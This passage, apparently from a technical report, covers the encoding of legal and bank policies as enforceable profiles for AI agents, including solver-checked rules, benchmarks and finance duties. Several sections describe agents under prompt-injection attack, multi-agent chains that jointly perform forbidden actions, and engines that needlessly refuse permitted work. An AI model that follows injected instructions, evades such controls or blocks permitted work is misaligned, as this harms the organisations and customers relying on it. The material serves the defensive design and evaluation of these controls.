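$P$ contains only the actions that are in every $P_i$, so a lower layer can remove permissions but not add them. $D$ contains every duty that is in at least one $D_i$, so a lower layer can add duties but not cancel them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* gives a short proof of the same property for its checker, which treats an action as safe only if every rule holds, so adding a rule can only make the checker stricter.

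For the archive agent, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | Permits deletion only if | Adds the duty to |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The agent uses an approved deletion tool | Record every deletion |
| Sector | Seven years have passed and there is no hold | Keep that record for ten years |
| Organisation | Two officers approve, and mortgage files are at least twelve years old | Send the records office a weekly list |
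| Deployment | The file is in the retail archive | None |

A nine-year-old mortgage file is old enough to delete under the sector's rule but not under the bank's, so the bank keeps it. If the deployment team set a five-year retention period, it would have no effect, because the sector's rule would still block the deletion of a six-year-old file.

Software can catch such a mistake earlier. OpenClaw Enterprise's *Policy Domains Reference* describes four levels of policy for workplace agents, from the whole enterprise down to a single user. If someone tries to save a policy that is more permissive than the level above, the system rejects it. This automatic check is worth having because even people who know the rule well can break it. One of the reference's own examples would fail the check. The enterprise policy caps a Google Drive connection at "confidential" data, but the sample override for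 a legal team raises the cap to "restricted", the most sensitive class.

Rego and Cedar don't automatically intersect the permissions of different layers. When several Rego rules define "allow", satisfying any one of them is enough, and in Cedar one matching permission is enough if no prohibition applies. Loading all four layers into one set of rules therefore produces the union of their permissions, and the deployment team's five-year rule would take effect. To prevent this, the control software can evaluate each layer separately and require all of them to allow the request, or the lower layers can contain only prohibitions.

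Loading policies in a set order does not replace a rule for combining them. pg_policy's *Policy packs* describes ready-made rules for agents that query databases, with a baseline to load first and then packs for sectors such as finance or healthcare. Loading a rule under an existing name updates the old rule, which is convenient for new versions. But a sector pack that happens to reuse a baseline rule's name could replace the baseline rule with a weaker one.

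### When layers conflict

Intersection works for permissions because doing nothing always complies with them, but inaction can breach a duty. Suppose one layer requires the bank to keep a file for seven years, and another requires it to erase a former customer's personal data within 30 days of a request. The union contains both duties, so if a customer whose account closed last year asks for erasure, the bank breaches one duty by deleting the file and the other by keeping it. Failing closed doesn't solve the problem, because the file stays in place and the bank breaches the erasure duty.

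Someone with legal authority has to decide which duty prevails. If the legislature has already done so through an exception, the author has to encode the exception along with the duty. Otherwise the profile needs an explicit order of precedence, such as legal holds over retention periods and retention periods over erasure requests. A language for duties can express this order directly. In Rego, the author has to build it into the logic, and Open Policy Agent raises an error if two rules give the same decision different values. That error is useful if the control software passes it to a person before the 30 days run out.

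Layers can also be too strict when combined. If the sector layer allows only storage inside the country and the bank's layer allows only one foreign supplier, no storage is allowed. The agent then can't do its job, even though the profile is consistent.

A lower layer cannot grant an exception to a higher layer's rules, even in an emergency. If a rural clinic sometimes needs to work without a second doctor, the layer that requires the second doctor has to state the exception, who may use it, and for how long.

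### Policy Cards

Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposed a standard format that brings most of these elements together in one file. A Policy Card is a structured document for one deployment, and its schema, the formal description of what the file must contain, has ten sections:

- the card's name, version, owner and dates
- its scope, including the jurisdiction
- the laws and policies it draws on
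- controls, which are rules with an actor, action, resource, condition and effect (allow, deny or escalate)
- duties, such as telling a customer about fees
- monitoring, including what to log and for how long
- performance targets, and events that count as automatic failures
- rules for changing the card
- a mapping to external standards
- references to related documents

The archive rule would fit easily, with its source in the third section, its decisions in the controls, and its record in the duties and monitoring. A profile can also include exceptions, each of which needs an approver, a justification and a time limit. A sample card for clinical triage lets remote clinics override a rule for up to 12 hours, with two people's approval and a reference for a follow-up call.

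A validator checks each card before use. It rejects missing or unknown sections, badly formatted dates, and effects other than the three in the schema. It also checks that the card names at least one automatic failure, that the evidence needed for each duty appears in the logs, and that the logs are kept for at least as long as the interval between reviews. These checks cover only the card's form. For example, the sample banking card specifies that logs are kept for 90 days and reviewed every 14 days, so it passes even if the law requires logs to be kept longer.

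The banking card, which governs an agent that makes payments, also shows how much a valid card can leave open. The paper prints three of its rules. One allows payments of up to 2,000 to a familiar payee if the identity check, risk score and other signals are good. Another escalates payments with certain warning signs, including a first payment of 1,000 or more to a new payee. The third refuses payments after a failed identity check, a sanctions match or similar.

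These rules don't cover a payment of 2,500 to a familiar payee with no warning signs, or a payment of 500 to a new payee. A payment of 100 to a familiar payee with a location mismatch can match both "allow" and "escalate". Other rules in the card may settle these cases, but none of the checks Mavračić lists would find such gaps and overlaps. An author has to look for them with test cases or the kind of analysis that Cedar supports.

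The mapping section links parts of a card to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act. Each link is a short code, and the validator requires at least one code for each of the three. The codes help an auditor find the relevant part of the card. A code shows only that the author considered a rule relevant to a clause, so the auditor still has to judge whether the rule satisfies that clause.

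Mavračić evaluated the format only through examples. Cards for banking, clinical triage and military mission planning all pass the validator, which shows that one format can hold rules from very different sectors. Mavračić did not measure whether any agent or policy engine enforced a card correctly, and left translating cards into Rego or Cedar and layering several jurisdictions' rules to future work. Mavračić also envisages agents that read their own cards and decide whether an action complies. If a language model does this, the card becomes another plain-language instruction, so the policy engine has to read the card to guarantee compliance.

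### Words that resist encoding

The deletion clause was fairly easy to encode because it depends on a date, a register and a count of approvers. Suppose the policy also required staff to keep a file for longer "where a dispute is reasonably foreseeable". No system in the bank records whether a dispute is foreseeable. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the uncertainty about how a rule applies in some cases. *Metis AI* (2026) quotes his distinction between a concept's "core of settled meaning" and the "penumbra of doubt" around it. A lawyer's letter threatening to sue is clearly in the core of "foreseeable", while an angry phone call is in the penumbra.

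Legislators often leave terms vague on purpose. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives "reasonable", "good faith" and "material" as examples, and argues that they leave room for context and changing social norms. A policy profile that replaces "reasonable" with a number removes that room. Deadlines, tax calculations and eligibility rules are much better candidates for precise definition, according to *Closing the Loop* (2026).

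The share of a profile that software can enforce depends on the field. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements from three sets of agent tasks and judged that code could enforce 74% of them, nearly always with simple checks. The share was 94% for an in-car assistant, 82% for an airline and 60% for medical records. The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common-sense judgments, such as what counts as an explicit request.

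The percentages are only a rough guide, because they come from policies for test agents, not from laws, and a language model wrote the medical ones. Ten of the 34 "enforceable" medical requirements were beyond the researchers' own knowledge and needed details that only a clinician could supply, such as the right dosage units for different drugs.

A policy writer can replace a vague rule with a precise one that is easier to check. An airline's policy barred its agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This is enforceable, but it would turn away a customer who asked to be paid for a ruined holiday. The bank could similarly keep every file for two years after a written complaint, but it would then keep some files needlessly and miss disputes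 that began with a phone call.

Software can also check how someone reached a judgement without making the judgement. *Closing the Loop* suggests verifying that a legal argument addresses every required factor in the right order. For the archive, the control software could refuse a deletion until an officer had entered reasons under "complaints", "open claims" and "correspondence with lawyers", but it could not assess whether the reasons were good.

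The usual answer is to send the question to a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports Australian commentators' view that code suits only rules that spell out exactly what to do, and that a person has to decide wherever a provision calls for judgement. But the software still needs a trigger for doing so. For "reasonably foreseeable", it could refer any file with a complaint, a claim or a lawyer's letter in the past two years. Some questions will never reach a person if the trigger is too narrow, while one that is too broad will send officers thousands of files, which they may start approving without thinking. For a word like "suitable" in a rule on investment advice, there may be no useful trigger, because every recommendation raises the question. In that case, the agent can draft advice, but a person has to approve each recommendation.

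Once an officer has decided, the answer can go into the profile like any other fact, with the name of who supplied it, the date and the reasons. It also needs an expiry date, because a customer with no complaint today may write to a lawyer next month.

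## How a policy profile is checked against the rules it encodes

A policy profile can fail in three ways, and each needs a different kind of check. The profile may misstate the law, for example by counting the seven years a bank must keep customer files from the wrong date. Its rules may contradict one another or leave some requests without a proper answer. The software may also fail to enforce a correct profile.

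| Error | Example for the archive agent | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The profile misreads the law | The seven years run from the last transaction, not from the account's closure | People who know the law, comparing the profile's decisions with their own |
| The profile contradicts itself or has gaps | A file with an unknown hold status matches a permission but no prohibition | A solver or another automatic check of the rules |
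| The software does not enforce the profile | The engine ignores the legal-hold condition | Requests sent to the running system, with its decisions compared with the profile |

A check designed to catch one kind of error can miss most errors of another kind. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, used a language model to turn sentences from requirements documents into access rules. One test used 120 rules that gave access to more than the source sentence allowed, such as a patient's whole record instead of a medical identifier. Checks of the rules' structure caught only 11 of them, because a rule that names the wrong resource can still be well formed.

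Habib and colleagues also loaded their rules into the Policy Machine, a policy engine from NIST, and sent it 390 requests, all of which it decided as expected. But the engine can't evaluate a condition such as "after registration closes", so it granted 98 of the 715 permissions at all times. The test missed this because the expected decisions ignored the conditions too. When the researchers left out the conditional permissions, the engine refused 23 requests it had previously allowed. Testers should therefore work out the expected decisions from the written profile, not from the version loaded into the engine.

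### Searching for contradictions and gaps

Automatic checks find contradictions and gaps much more reliably than a reader does. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes an experiment with planted faults. Static checks, which analyse rules without running them, found every structural fault. Language models that reviewed code and prompts did much worse. With 64 rules, they found an unreachable rule (one that can never apply) in only two or three of ten cases.

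A solver can search for subtler faults. It is a program that takes a set of logical conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, use a solver to check rules that a language model has written:

1. The designers describe requests with a fixed list of facts, each with only a few possible values. One fact might be whether an account number came from the user or from outside text.
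2. The model proposes rules based on descriptions of the tools, records of normal tasks and records of earlier failures.
3. The solver searches for a request that the rules permit but a security assertion forbids. A security assertion is a statement that must hold for every request, such as "the agent never deletes a file unless the file is known to be free of legal holds".
4. If the solver finds such a request, the model uses it as a counterexample to revise the rules, and the solver searches again.
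5. Once the solver has proved that no such request exists for any assertion, an administrator reviews the rules and approves them for use.

For each assertion $A_{\mathrm{sec}}$, the solver tries to satisfy this formula:

$$\exists\, r, v:\quad \mathrm{Domain}_R(r)\;\land\;\mathcal{P}_{\mathrm{sem}}(r,v)\;\land\;\lnot A_{\mathrm{sec}}(r,v)$$

Here $r$ describes a request and $v$ is a decision. The formula is true when $r$ is a possible request, the policy gives it the decision $v$, and this decision breaks the assertion.

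Suppose the model proposes rules that deny deletion of a file on hold and otherwise allow it after seven years with two approvals. Without a tester having to think of the case, the solver could return the file of an account that closed in 2018, with two approvals and a hold status of "unknown". The rules would let the agent delete that file, so the model would have to add a rule for unknown holds.

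Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write rules over ten rounds, with human review, and tested them on two public sets of simulated tasks in which agents encounter prompt injections. Across four agent models, attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of attacked runs with the rules, compared with 3.1% to 11.1% without them. But the agents usually completed fewer ordinary tasks. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

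| Rules in force | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| Developed on the same task set | 60.0% | 0.7% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| Developed on the other task set | 10.0% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 0.0% |

Rules developed for one set of tasks prevented most of the work in the other, so a hospital shouldn't expect to reuse rules generated for a bank. The solver would not flag rules that are too restrictive, because a policy that refuses everything satisfies every assertion of the form "the agent never...". A good set of assertions also covers actions the policy must allow, such as deleting a nine-year-old file that has two approvals and no hold.

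The number of ordinary tasks the agent completes also depends on which model writes the rules. In a version without human review, three models each wrote a set of rules. Attack success stayed below 1% with all three sets, but task completion ranged from 28% to 53%.

The solver's proof also assumes that the facts about each request are correct. While the agent is running, a language model fills in some of these facts, including where a value came from. If an attacker misleads that model, the policy engine will apply a sound rule to false information.

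### Why a solver cannot find a misreading

A solver compares one formal statement with another, so it can check a policy profile only against someone's formal statement of what the law means.

Suppose the statute counts the seven years from the end of the calendar year in which the account closed, but the profile's author counts from the day of closure in both the profile and the security assertion. The solver will correctly prove that no request can violate the assertion, but the agent could still delete the file for an account that closed on 3 March 2018 almost ten months too early.

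Even with more proof, someone still has to check the specification. *interwhen* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes the specification, the code and the proof, but a person checks the specification. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends adding test scenarios written by someone else, since an author who misread the law will probably write tests with the same mistake. It also recommends mutation tests, in which testers deliberately change a rule to see whether any test fails.

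A solver can help locate a possible misreading of a rule by comparing several readings of it. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models encode ten provisions of EU law, then used a solver to list the cases on which two encodings disagreed. Of the pairs with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. One of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6, also turned selected cases into short scenarios for a legal expert to judge.

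One scenario concerned a system marketed to police forces that infers people's race from their faces. Four of the eight encodings of Article 5 of the AI Act prohibited it. The difference came from an exception for law enforcement, whose wording is also interpreted differently in the European Commission's guidelines and by civil-society groups. A bank or police force with only one of these encodings would not have known that it had adopted a disputed interpretation.

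A lawyer should choose between the readings, since a lawyer can consult related articles, official guidelines and court decisions. The models in this study saw only the text of each provision. A lawyer may also notice an error that all the encodings share, which comparing them can't reveal. In a case about unfair contract terms, the solver exposed one model's mistake. But that model had also mistaken a default case for a complete definition, and so had one of the models that disagreed with it.

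Domain experts can check whether the profile matches how people actually work. A records officer might know, for example, that one branch keeps its legal holds in a spreadsheet and never enters them in the central register. A rule that relies on the register could miss those holds even if it states the law correctly.

### VeriWeave Govern's 150 cases

Experts who can't read Rego or Cedar can still say what should happen in a particular case. To test their policy engine, VeriWeave Govern, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues wrote 150 scenarios based on official EU and Austrian legal sources, with 50 each on public administration, company IT, and data and AI governance. Two annotators independently chose "allow", "review" or "deny" for each scenario, without seeing the developers' provisional answers or any system's predictions. They agreed on all 150, choosing "allow" for 80, "review" for 20 and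 "deny" for 50. This gives a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 1.0.

| System | Correct decisions | Wrongly allowed | Needlessly sent to review | Sent to review instead of denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, a language model | 146 (97.3%) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| VeriWeave Govern | 120 (80%) | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Open Policy Agent | 120 (80%) | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Cedar | 120 (80%) | 0 | 30 | 0 |

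The fault was probably in the policy rather than the policy engine, so this result is not a good reason to replace the engine with the language model. All three engines ran equivalent versions of the policy, and the developers had provisionally answered "review" in 30 cases that both annotators would allow. On a separate benchmark of 60,000 synthetic cases, VeriWeave Govern scored 98.9%. That benchmark's answer key followed the same logic as the engine, so the score mostly shows that the software enforces its rules. The 80% also reflects whether people agree with the rules.

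Gemma was not tested on the larger benchmark, which included forged and outdated evidence. It wrongly approved none of the 70 cases that required review or denial. If those cases were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on its rate of wrong approvals would be about 4%, which is far too high for a condition such as a legal hold.

The annotators probably agreed perfectly because the scenarios left little to interpret. By comparison, the three coders of the Australian Copyright Act produced no identical rules. The annotators also had to be familiar with only one relevant field, such as IT risk, and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues say the annotators' answers are not legal advice.

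### How well models translate written policies

Models can now write rules in a formal language cheaply and with few syntax errors. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected the instructions that 64 software projects give to coding agents and found 607 policies that an operating system could enforce, such as running tests before saving a change to the project. GPT-5.5 turned all 607 into rules that compiled, at about three cents each, and only two needed a second attempt. Two AI agents cross-checked all the rules, and people reviewed 100 of them.

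A rule that compiles may still be wrong. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ActPlane rules for 38 of the policies, and an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B worked through 114 scenarios with a violation and 76 without one. In 75.8% of scenarios, the agent either corrected its violation or finished permitted work without interference. Under three existing types of control, it did so in 45% to 49%. Some of the ActPlane rules were too narrow and missed violations, while others were too broad and stopped permitted work.

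Zheng and colleagues then showed the translating model the evidence from the failures and let it revise the rules once. Detection of violations rose from 77.2% to 94.7%. They measured this on the same scenarios that had prompted the revisions, so the gain on new cases may be smaller.

Some errors arise because most written policies require local knowledge. About 74% of the policies that software could observe depended on details of the project or the current task. For example, following "Run the full test suite" requires knowing which command to use.

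The model in that study received each policy as a separate statement. Finding the policies in ordinary documents is harder. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) gave four models the design documents for a human resources application and a security operations application, and compared the rules they extracted with lists written by security engineers. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the human resources rules and 19.4% of the security ones. The other three found less than 18% of the rules for either application. When GPT-4o enforced policies written as prompts, it classified 70% to 73% of inputs correctly. Current models would probably do better, but engineers would still need to look for missing rules, because a missing rule causes no compiler error and the solver finds it only if someone has written an assertion that covers it.

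One way to find omissions is to number every requirement in the source and link it to the rules that encode it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that creates these links in both directions, which exposes requirements without rules and rules without a stated basis. A model then explains each rule in plain language without seeing the original requirement, so that it can't repeat the requirement's wording. The system compares this explanation with the requirement.

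Habib and colleagues measured how much a similar check helps. Their system translated 714 sentences and made errors in 31. In most of these, it recorded a permission or duty only as a statement that one thing belongs to another. The check sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person, including 26 of the 31 with errors. The person would read about 75 sentences instead of 714, but would not see the other five errors.

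### Effects on compliance and task completion

Two studies used language models to translate policies, then used the results to guide agents through simulated customer service. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) used GPT 5.4 to turn each company's policy into a workflow of the steps the agent must take. During each conversation, a second model tracks which steps are complete and gives the agent the next step. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a decision gate that checks an agent's proposed changes before they run. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the policies into code where records can settle the facts, and into yes-or-no questions where the facts depend on the conversation. A small model, Kev-27B, answers those questions.

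The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in every run, first without the check and then with it. Agents ran each task four times in the PolicyGuide tests and three times in the decision gate tests, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

| Check and agent model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuide, GPT 5.4 | 46.0% → 62.0% | 59.6% → 61.4% | 19.3% → 61.4% |
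| Decision gate, GPT-4.1 | 36.0% → 46.0% | Not tested | 11.4% → 17.5% |
| Decision gate, Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0% → 76.0% | Not tested | 39.5% → 80.7% |
| Decision gate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.0% → 66.0% | Not tested | 53.5% → 68.4% |
| Decision gate, Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 74.6% → 82.5% |

Both checks helped most in telecom, where the policy requires long sequences of troubleshooting steps. Agents often skip steps or give up early, and a check of only the final change would miss this. Kang and colleagues also counted how often the agent reached the right result by the required procedure. In telecom, this rate rose from 17.5% to 56.2%, so the guided agent still got the wrong result or didn't follow the procedure in 43.8% of its runs.

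The decision gate's gains are less certain. The telecom improvement disappeared when a different model played the customer. In another test, asking a gpt-oss-120b agent to reconsider every change helped it as much as the full gate did, but the same request did not help GPT-4.1. Some of the gate's benefit may therefore come from giving the agent a chance to reconsider.

In a labelled sample, 42 of 101 incorrect changes failed none of the compiled questions. The questions covered the airline's policy but not the customer's request, so booking the wrong flight can comply with every rule.

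Neither system can serve as an enforcement point. PolicyGuide stops the first unauthorised change after each customer message but allows an immediate repeat. The decision gate lets a change through unchecked after two failed attempts. A bank could use either to help its agent finish more work correctly, but it would still need a policy engine that keeps blocking unauthorised changes when the agent retries.

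### The cost of false refusals

Refusing or delaying a permitted action is also an error. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report that VeriWeave Govern sent 30 of 150 cases (20%) to needless review. But only 80 of the 150 cases should have been allowed, so the engine delayed 37.5% of permitted actions. The second figure is more useful for planning staffing. At that rate, if the archive agent proposed 200 permitted deletions a day and each needless review took five minutes, the bank would spend more than six hours a day on needless reviews.

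Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that overloaded staff may bypass the control altogether, which would weaken security. Refusing a request can also break the rules, as when a customer makes a valid request for erasure.

False refusals have several causes, so loosening the whole profile is a poor remedy. When Mohsenzadegan and colleagues stopped sending unrecognised actions to review, their engine wrongly allowed 12.8% of the cases in the larger benchmark. They recommend more specific rules and better evidence instead. The decision gate's developers had some success with targeted repairs. They gave the compiling model a set of calls that its code had flagged and asked it to fix any bugs it found. On airline tasks held back for testing, the revised code wrongly flagged 1.4% of correct changes, down from 11.3%.

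Their other remedy would be risky in a regulated setting. They assumed that real violations are rare and automatically dropped any question that flagged more than 10% of logged calls, which removed 17 of the 86 airline questions. A question may flag many calls because it is badly worded or because the agent often breaks the rule, and a person who knows the rule should decide which it is.

Before a profile takes effect, an organisation can run it in shadow mode, where the engine records its decisions but blocks nothing. Staff can then look for permitted work that the profile would have stopped. For each later version, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest rerunning a fixed set of cases and listing those that are newly allowed, reviewed or denied. A lawyer can read that list without reading the code.

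## Policy profiles and supervision in finance

Financial regulators were writing rules for automated systems long before AI agents existed, so a policy profile can draw on many existing rules. Some of them can be turned almost directly into checks that run before an agent acts. Others require human judgement, and for these the software can at most refer the question to the right person in time.

### Four duties as checks and records

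These four duties apply to US lenders, brokers and banks:

| Duty | Check | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reasons for refusing credit (Regulation B) | Every reason in the letter matches a factor that the decision used | The factors and their values, the policy version and the letter |
| Limits on orders before they reach the market (SEC Rule 15c3-5) | The order fits the credit or capital limit, has a plausible price and size, and does not repeat an earlier order | The order, the limits in force, the exposure at that moment and the decision |
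| Supervision of staff (FINRA Rule 3110) | The agent acts for an authorised employee, and a named supervisor receives its work for review | Who reviewed what, when, and what they changed |
| Reports of suspicious activity | Only an authorised person can file, the deadline is running, and nobody outside the case can see it | The alert, the evidence, the decision and the reasons for it |

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to accurately state the principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose an agent refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high, and a model then drafts a letter that cites a short credit history. The control software can catch the mismatch if the decision record and the letter both use reason codes from the same fixed list. If the letter is free text, a person or a second model has to compare it with the decision record.

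The sources for this check have changed. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that use AI not to pick reasons from a sample form unless those reasons matched the factors they had relied on. The Bureau withdrew the warning in May 2025. But as Guda and colleagues point out, the requirement is in Regulation B itself, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. A profile that cites the withdrawn warning should keep the check and replace the citation.

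Rule 15c3-5 is the closest of the four to a policy profile. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that stop an order before it leaves if it would break a preset limit. If $E$ is the value of the trades already made, $R$ the value of the orders still open, and $L$ the limit, a new order for $q$ shares at price $p$ may go ahead only if

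$$E + R + qp \le L$$

If the limit is \$1,000,000 and \$900,000 is already committed, an order for \$80,000 passes. But if two agents each propose such an order at the same moment, both can pass, bringing the total to \$1,060,000. The control software must therefore check the limit and reserve the amount in one indivisible step, as He and Yu's gateway does with approvals. The rule also requires the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so limits that an agent's vendor sets and can change are not enough.

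A check can also be in the wrong place. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over \$460 million. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the point just before its router sent orders to the market.

Rule 3110 of FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, requires a firm to supervise its staff through a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. An AI agent is not a member of staff, so in practice the duty falls on whoever uses the agent and whoever supervises that person. According to Guda and colleagues, FINRA's 2026 oversight report is the first to treat AI agents as a separate category, and it holds firms responsible for decisions that AI influences, however autonomous the system. A profile can require a named supervisor for every agent and block any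 agent that lacks one, but it can't establish that the supervisor's reviews are any good.

Suspicious-activity reports are the hardest of the four to encode. A US bank generally has 30 days to file after it detects facts that may call for a report, and it must not tell the customer. Whether the facts are suspicious is a judgement, so Hsu and colleagues do not let their example agent for financial-crime alerts file reports. The agent may read the case, draft a narrative and recommend what to do, but it may not close the case, freeze an account or contact anyone. A single invented fact in a draft narrative breaches a floor, a minimum standard that good work elsewhere cannot offset.

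Refusing the agent's actions does not pause the 30-day deadline, so the profile needs a timer that alerts someone well before it expires. The profile also has to restrict what the agent can read, because a customer-service agent with access to the case notes could reveal the investigation while answering an innocent question. Access to the audit log should be restricted too, so that not every engineer who debugs the agent can see which customers are under suspicion.

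Guda and colleagues cite work by Rashie and Rashi that uses the Lean language to express financial rules as conditions a computer can prove. Their examples are Rule 15c3-5, Rule 3110 and a 2011 bulletin on model risk from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks. The OCC rescinded the bulletin in April 2026 (OCC, 2026). A proof about the bulletin is still logically valid, but it no longer shows compliance with anything in force.

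### The four axes of a deployment

Individual duties don't describe an agent as a whole. For that, Hsu and colleagues use the four axes of their Agent Reliability Profile. The scope of a deployment $D$ is

$$S(D) = (T,\; O,\; A^{+},\; A^{-},\; C)$$

Here $T$, $O$ and $C$ are the autonomy tier, operating domain and controls. The action axis splits into permitted classes, $A^{+}$, and prohibited classes, $A^{-}$.

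The autonomy tier depends on what the agent does and on who takes over when it cannot continue:

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests only | Nobody needs to, since a person does the work | Drafts a summary of an earnings call |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person | Drafts one email about a fee change |
| T2 | Works through a task, with approval for every material action | The person | Fills in a loan application and pauses before each write |
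| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure | The person, after a handoff | Closes low-risk trading alerts and escalates the rest |
| T4 | Acts without approval inside limits that software enforces | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Approves or declines card payments within milliseconds |

If nobody has specified a deployment's limits or fallback, it gets the status U, for unprofiled. The bank then has to fix the deployment, suspend it or formally accept a high risk.

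A higher tier is not always more dangerous. Hsu and colleagues argue that a T4 system with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback has stopped paying attention. Research on automation has found that people who monitor a competent system do tend to become slow and disengaged.

The operating domain covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. Hsu and colleagues give an open list of 52 candidate use cases in finance. They also define twelve classes of action, ordered roughly by how hard the result is to undo. The last column below applies these classes to the payment-exceptions agent.

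| Class | Example | Can someone undo it? | Payment-exceptions agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions | Nothing to undo | Permitted |
| A2 Analyse | Reconcile figures | Nothing to undo | Permitted |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo | Yes | Permitted |
| A4 Recommend or route | Propose an escalation | Yes | Not listed |
| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Yes | Permitted |
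| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partly | Not listed |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hardly | Prohibited |
| A8 Make a bounded transaction | Block a card | Partly | Not listed |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No | Prohibited |
| A10 File with a regulator | File a suspicious-activity report | No, and it has legal effect | Not listed |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it adds further risk | Not listed |
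| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | It multiplies what the agent can do | Not listed |

In the example as Hsu and colleagues describe it, half of the classes appear in neither of the agent's lists. A policy engine needs a rule for these too, and refusal is the safe default.

The fourth axis, the controls, has a catalogue of 55 entries in six layers, from the model out to the platform that hosts the agent. Hsu and colleagues do not choose specific controls for this agent, so the ones below are an illustration, as is the default:

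```
AGENT      payment exceptions
AUTONOMY   T2: a clerk approves every material action
DOMAIN     payments that the bank's systems could not complete
PERMIT     A1 read, A2 analyse, A3 draft, A5 write internally
PROHIBIT   A7 communicate externally, A9 move funds
DEFAULT    refuse any class not listed

CONTROLS
  no tool or account that can release money
  read-only access to the supplier directory
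  approval tied to one payment and one account number
  every call logged before it runs
  a stop switch that staff have tested

VALID      one month, or until the model, a tool, a credential
           or a control changes
```

### Requests to the payment-exceptions agent

Take the returned €4,200 supplier payment with the swapped digits. While working on it, the agent might make these requests:

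| Request | Class | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rejection message and the customer's instruction | A1 | Allow |
| Write the corrected number to the repair file | A5 | Review, then allow once a clerk approves that number for that payment |
| Release the €4,200 | A9 | Deny and log |
| Email the supplier to confirm the number | A7 | Deny |
| Draft the same email for the clerk | A3 | Allow |
| Correct the number in the supplier directory | A5 | Deny, because the directory is read-only |
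| Clear a sanctions alert that is holding up the payment | Outside the domain | Deny and pass to the team that handles such alerts |
| Create a second agent to look for similar errors | A12 | Deny, because the profile does not list the class |

The bank needs all four axes to get these answers. Correcting the repair file and correcting the directory belong to the same action class, internal writes, and only the controls distinguish them. Hsu and colleagues list screening alerts, such as the sanctions alert, as a different use case from payment repair, and testing an agent on one provides no evidence about the other.

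The forbidden transfer would fail even if the policy engine failed, because the agent has no account that could carry it out. A write to the repair file can be reversed only until another system reads the file and makes a payment. If the bank's payment system does this automatically every hour, an A5 action becomes an A9 action within the hour, and the clerk who approves the correction is in effect approving a payment. Hsu and colleagues discuss a related problem in groups of agents, and would test the whole chain of actions to catch it. One agent retrieves data, another builds a transaction and a third submits it, so together they do something none of them may do alone.

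In the example, the agent's credential also refers to its profile, so the payments platform can confirm which deployment is calling and what it is allowed to do.

The Agent Reliability Profile deliberately leaves out fairness, explainability and consumer compliance. A lending agent with an excellent profile could therefore still send applicants the wrong reasons for a refusal, so the lender needs the Regulation B check as well. The scheme is a working draft. Its first planned test is whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words, and nobody has reported a result yet.

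### An identity-checking deployment

Guda and colleagues' deployment provides some evidence of how such controls work in practice. It uses agents to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. Before the agents, staff and simple rules handled around 100 cases a day, and a typical case took two to three days. Now one agent coordinates others that verify documents, retrieve credit data and work out which further checks the policy requires. About four in five cases finish the same day without a person. The rest go to human review and finish within a week, so some may take longer than before.

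The four in five also leaves out people who never got in. Roughly one in nine applicants had only one working contact channel, usually because they had lost access to an old email address, and the product required two. If that is one in nine of everyone who applied, the agents resolved about

$$\tfrac{8}{9} \times \tfrac{4}{5} \approx 71\%$$

of all applications. Guda and colleagues report no error rate, so the figures show that the system is fast, not that it decides correctly.

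They derive five control invariants, conditions that must hold for every case:

- **Case-bound continuity.** Every tool call, policy lookup, model call and decision carries the same case number.
- **Least-privilege tool access.** An agent can use only the tools that its role and workflow allow.
- **Current-policy grounding.** Every step that depends on a policy uses a version that is both approved and in effect.
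- **Redaction before inference.** The model receives selected fields with personal data removed, never the original documents.
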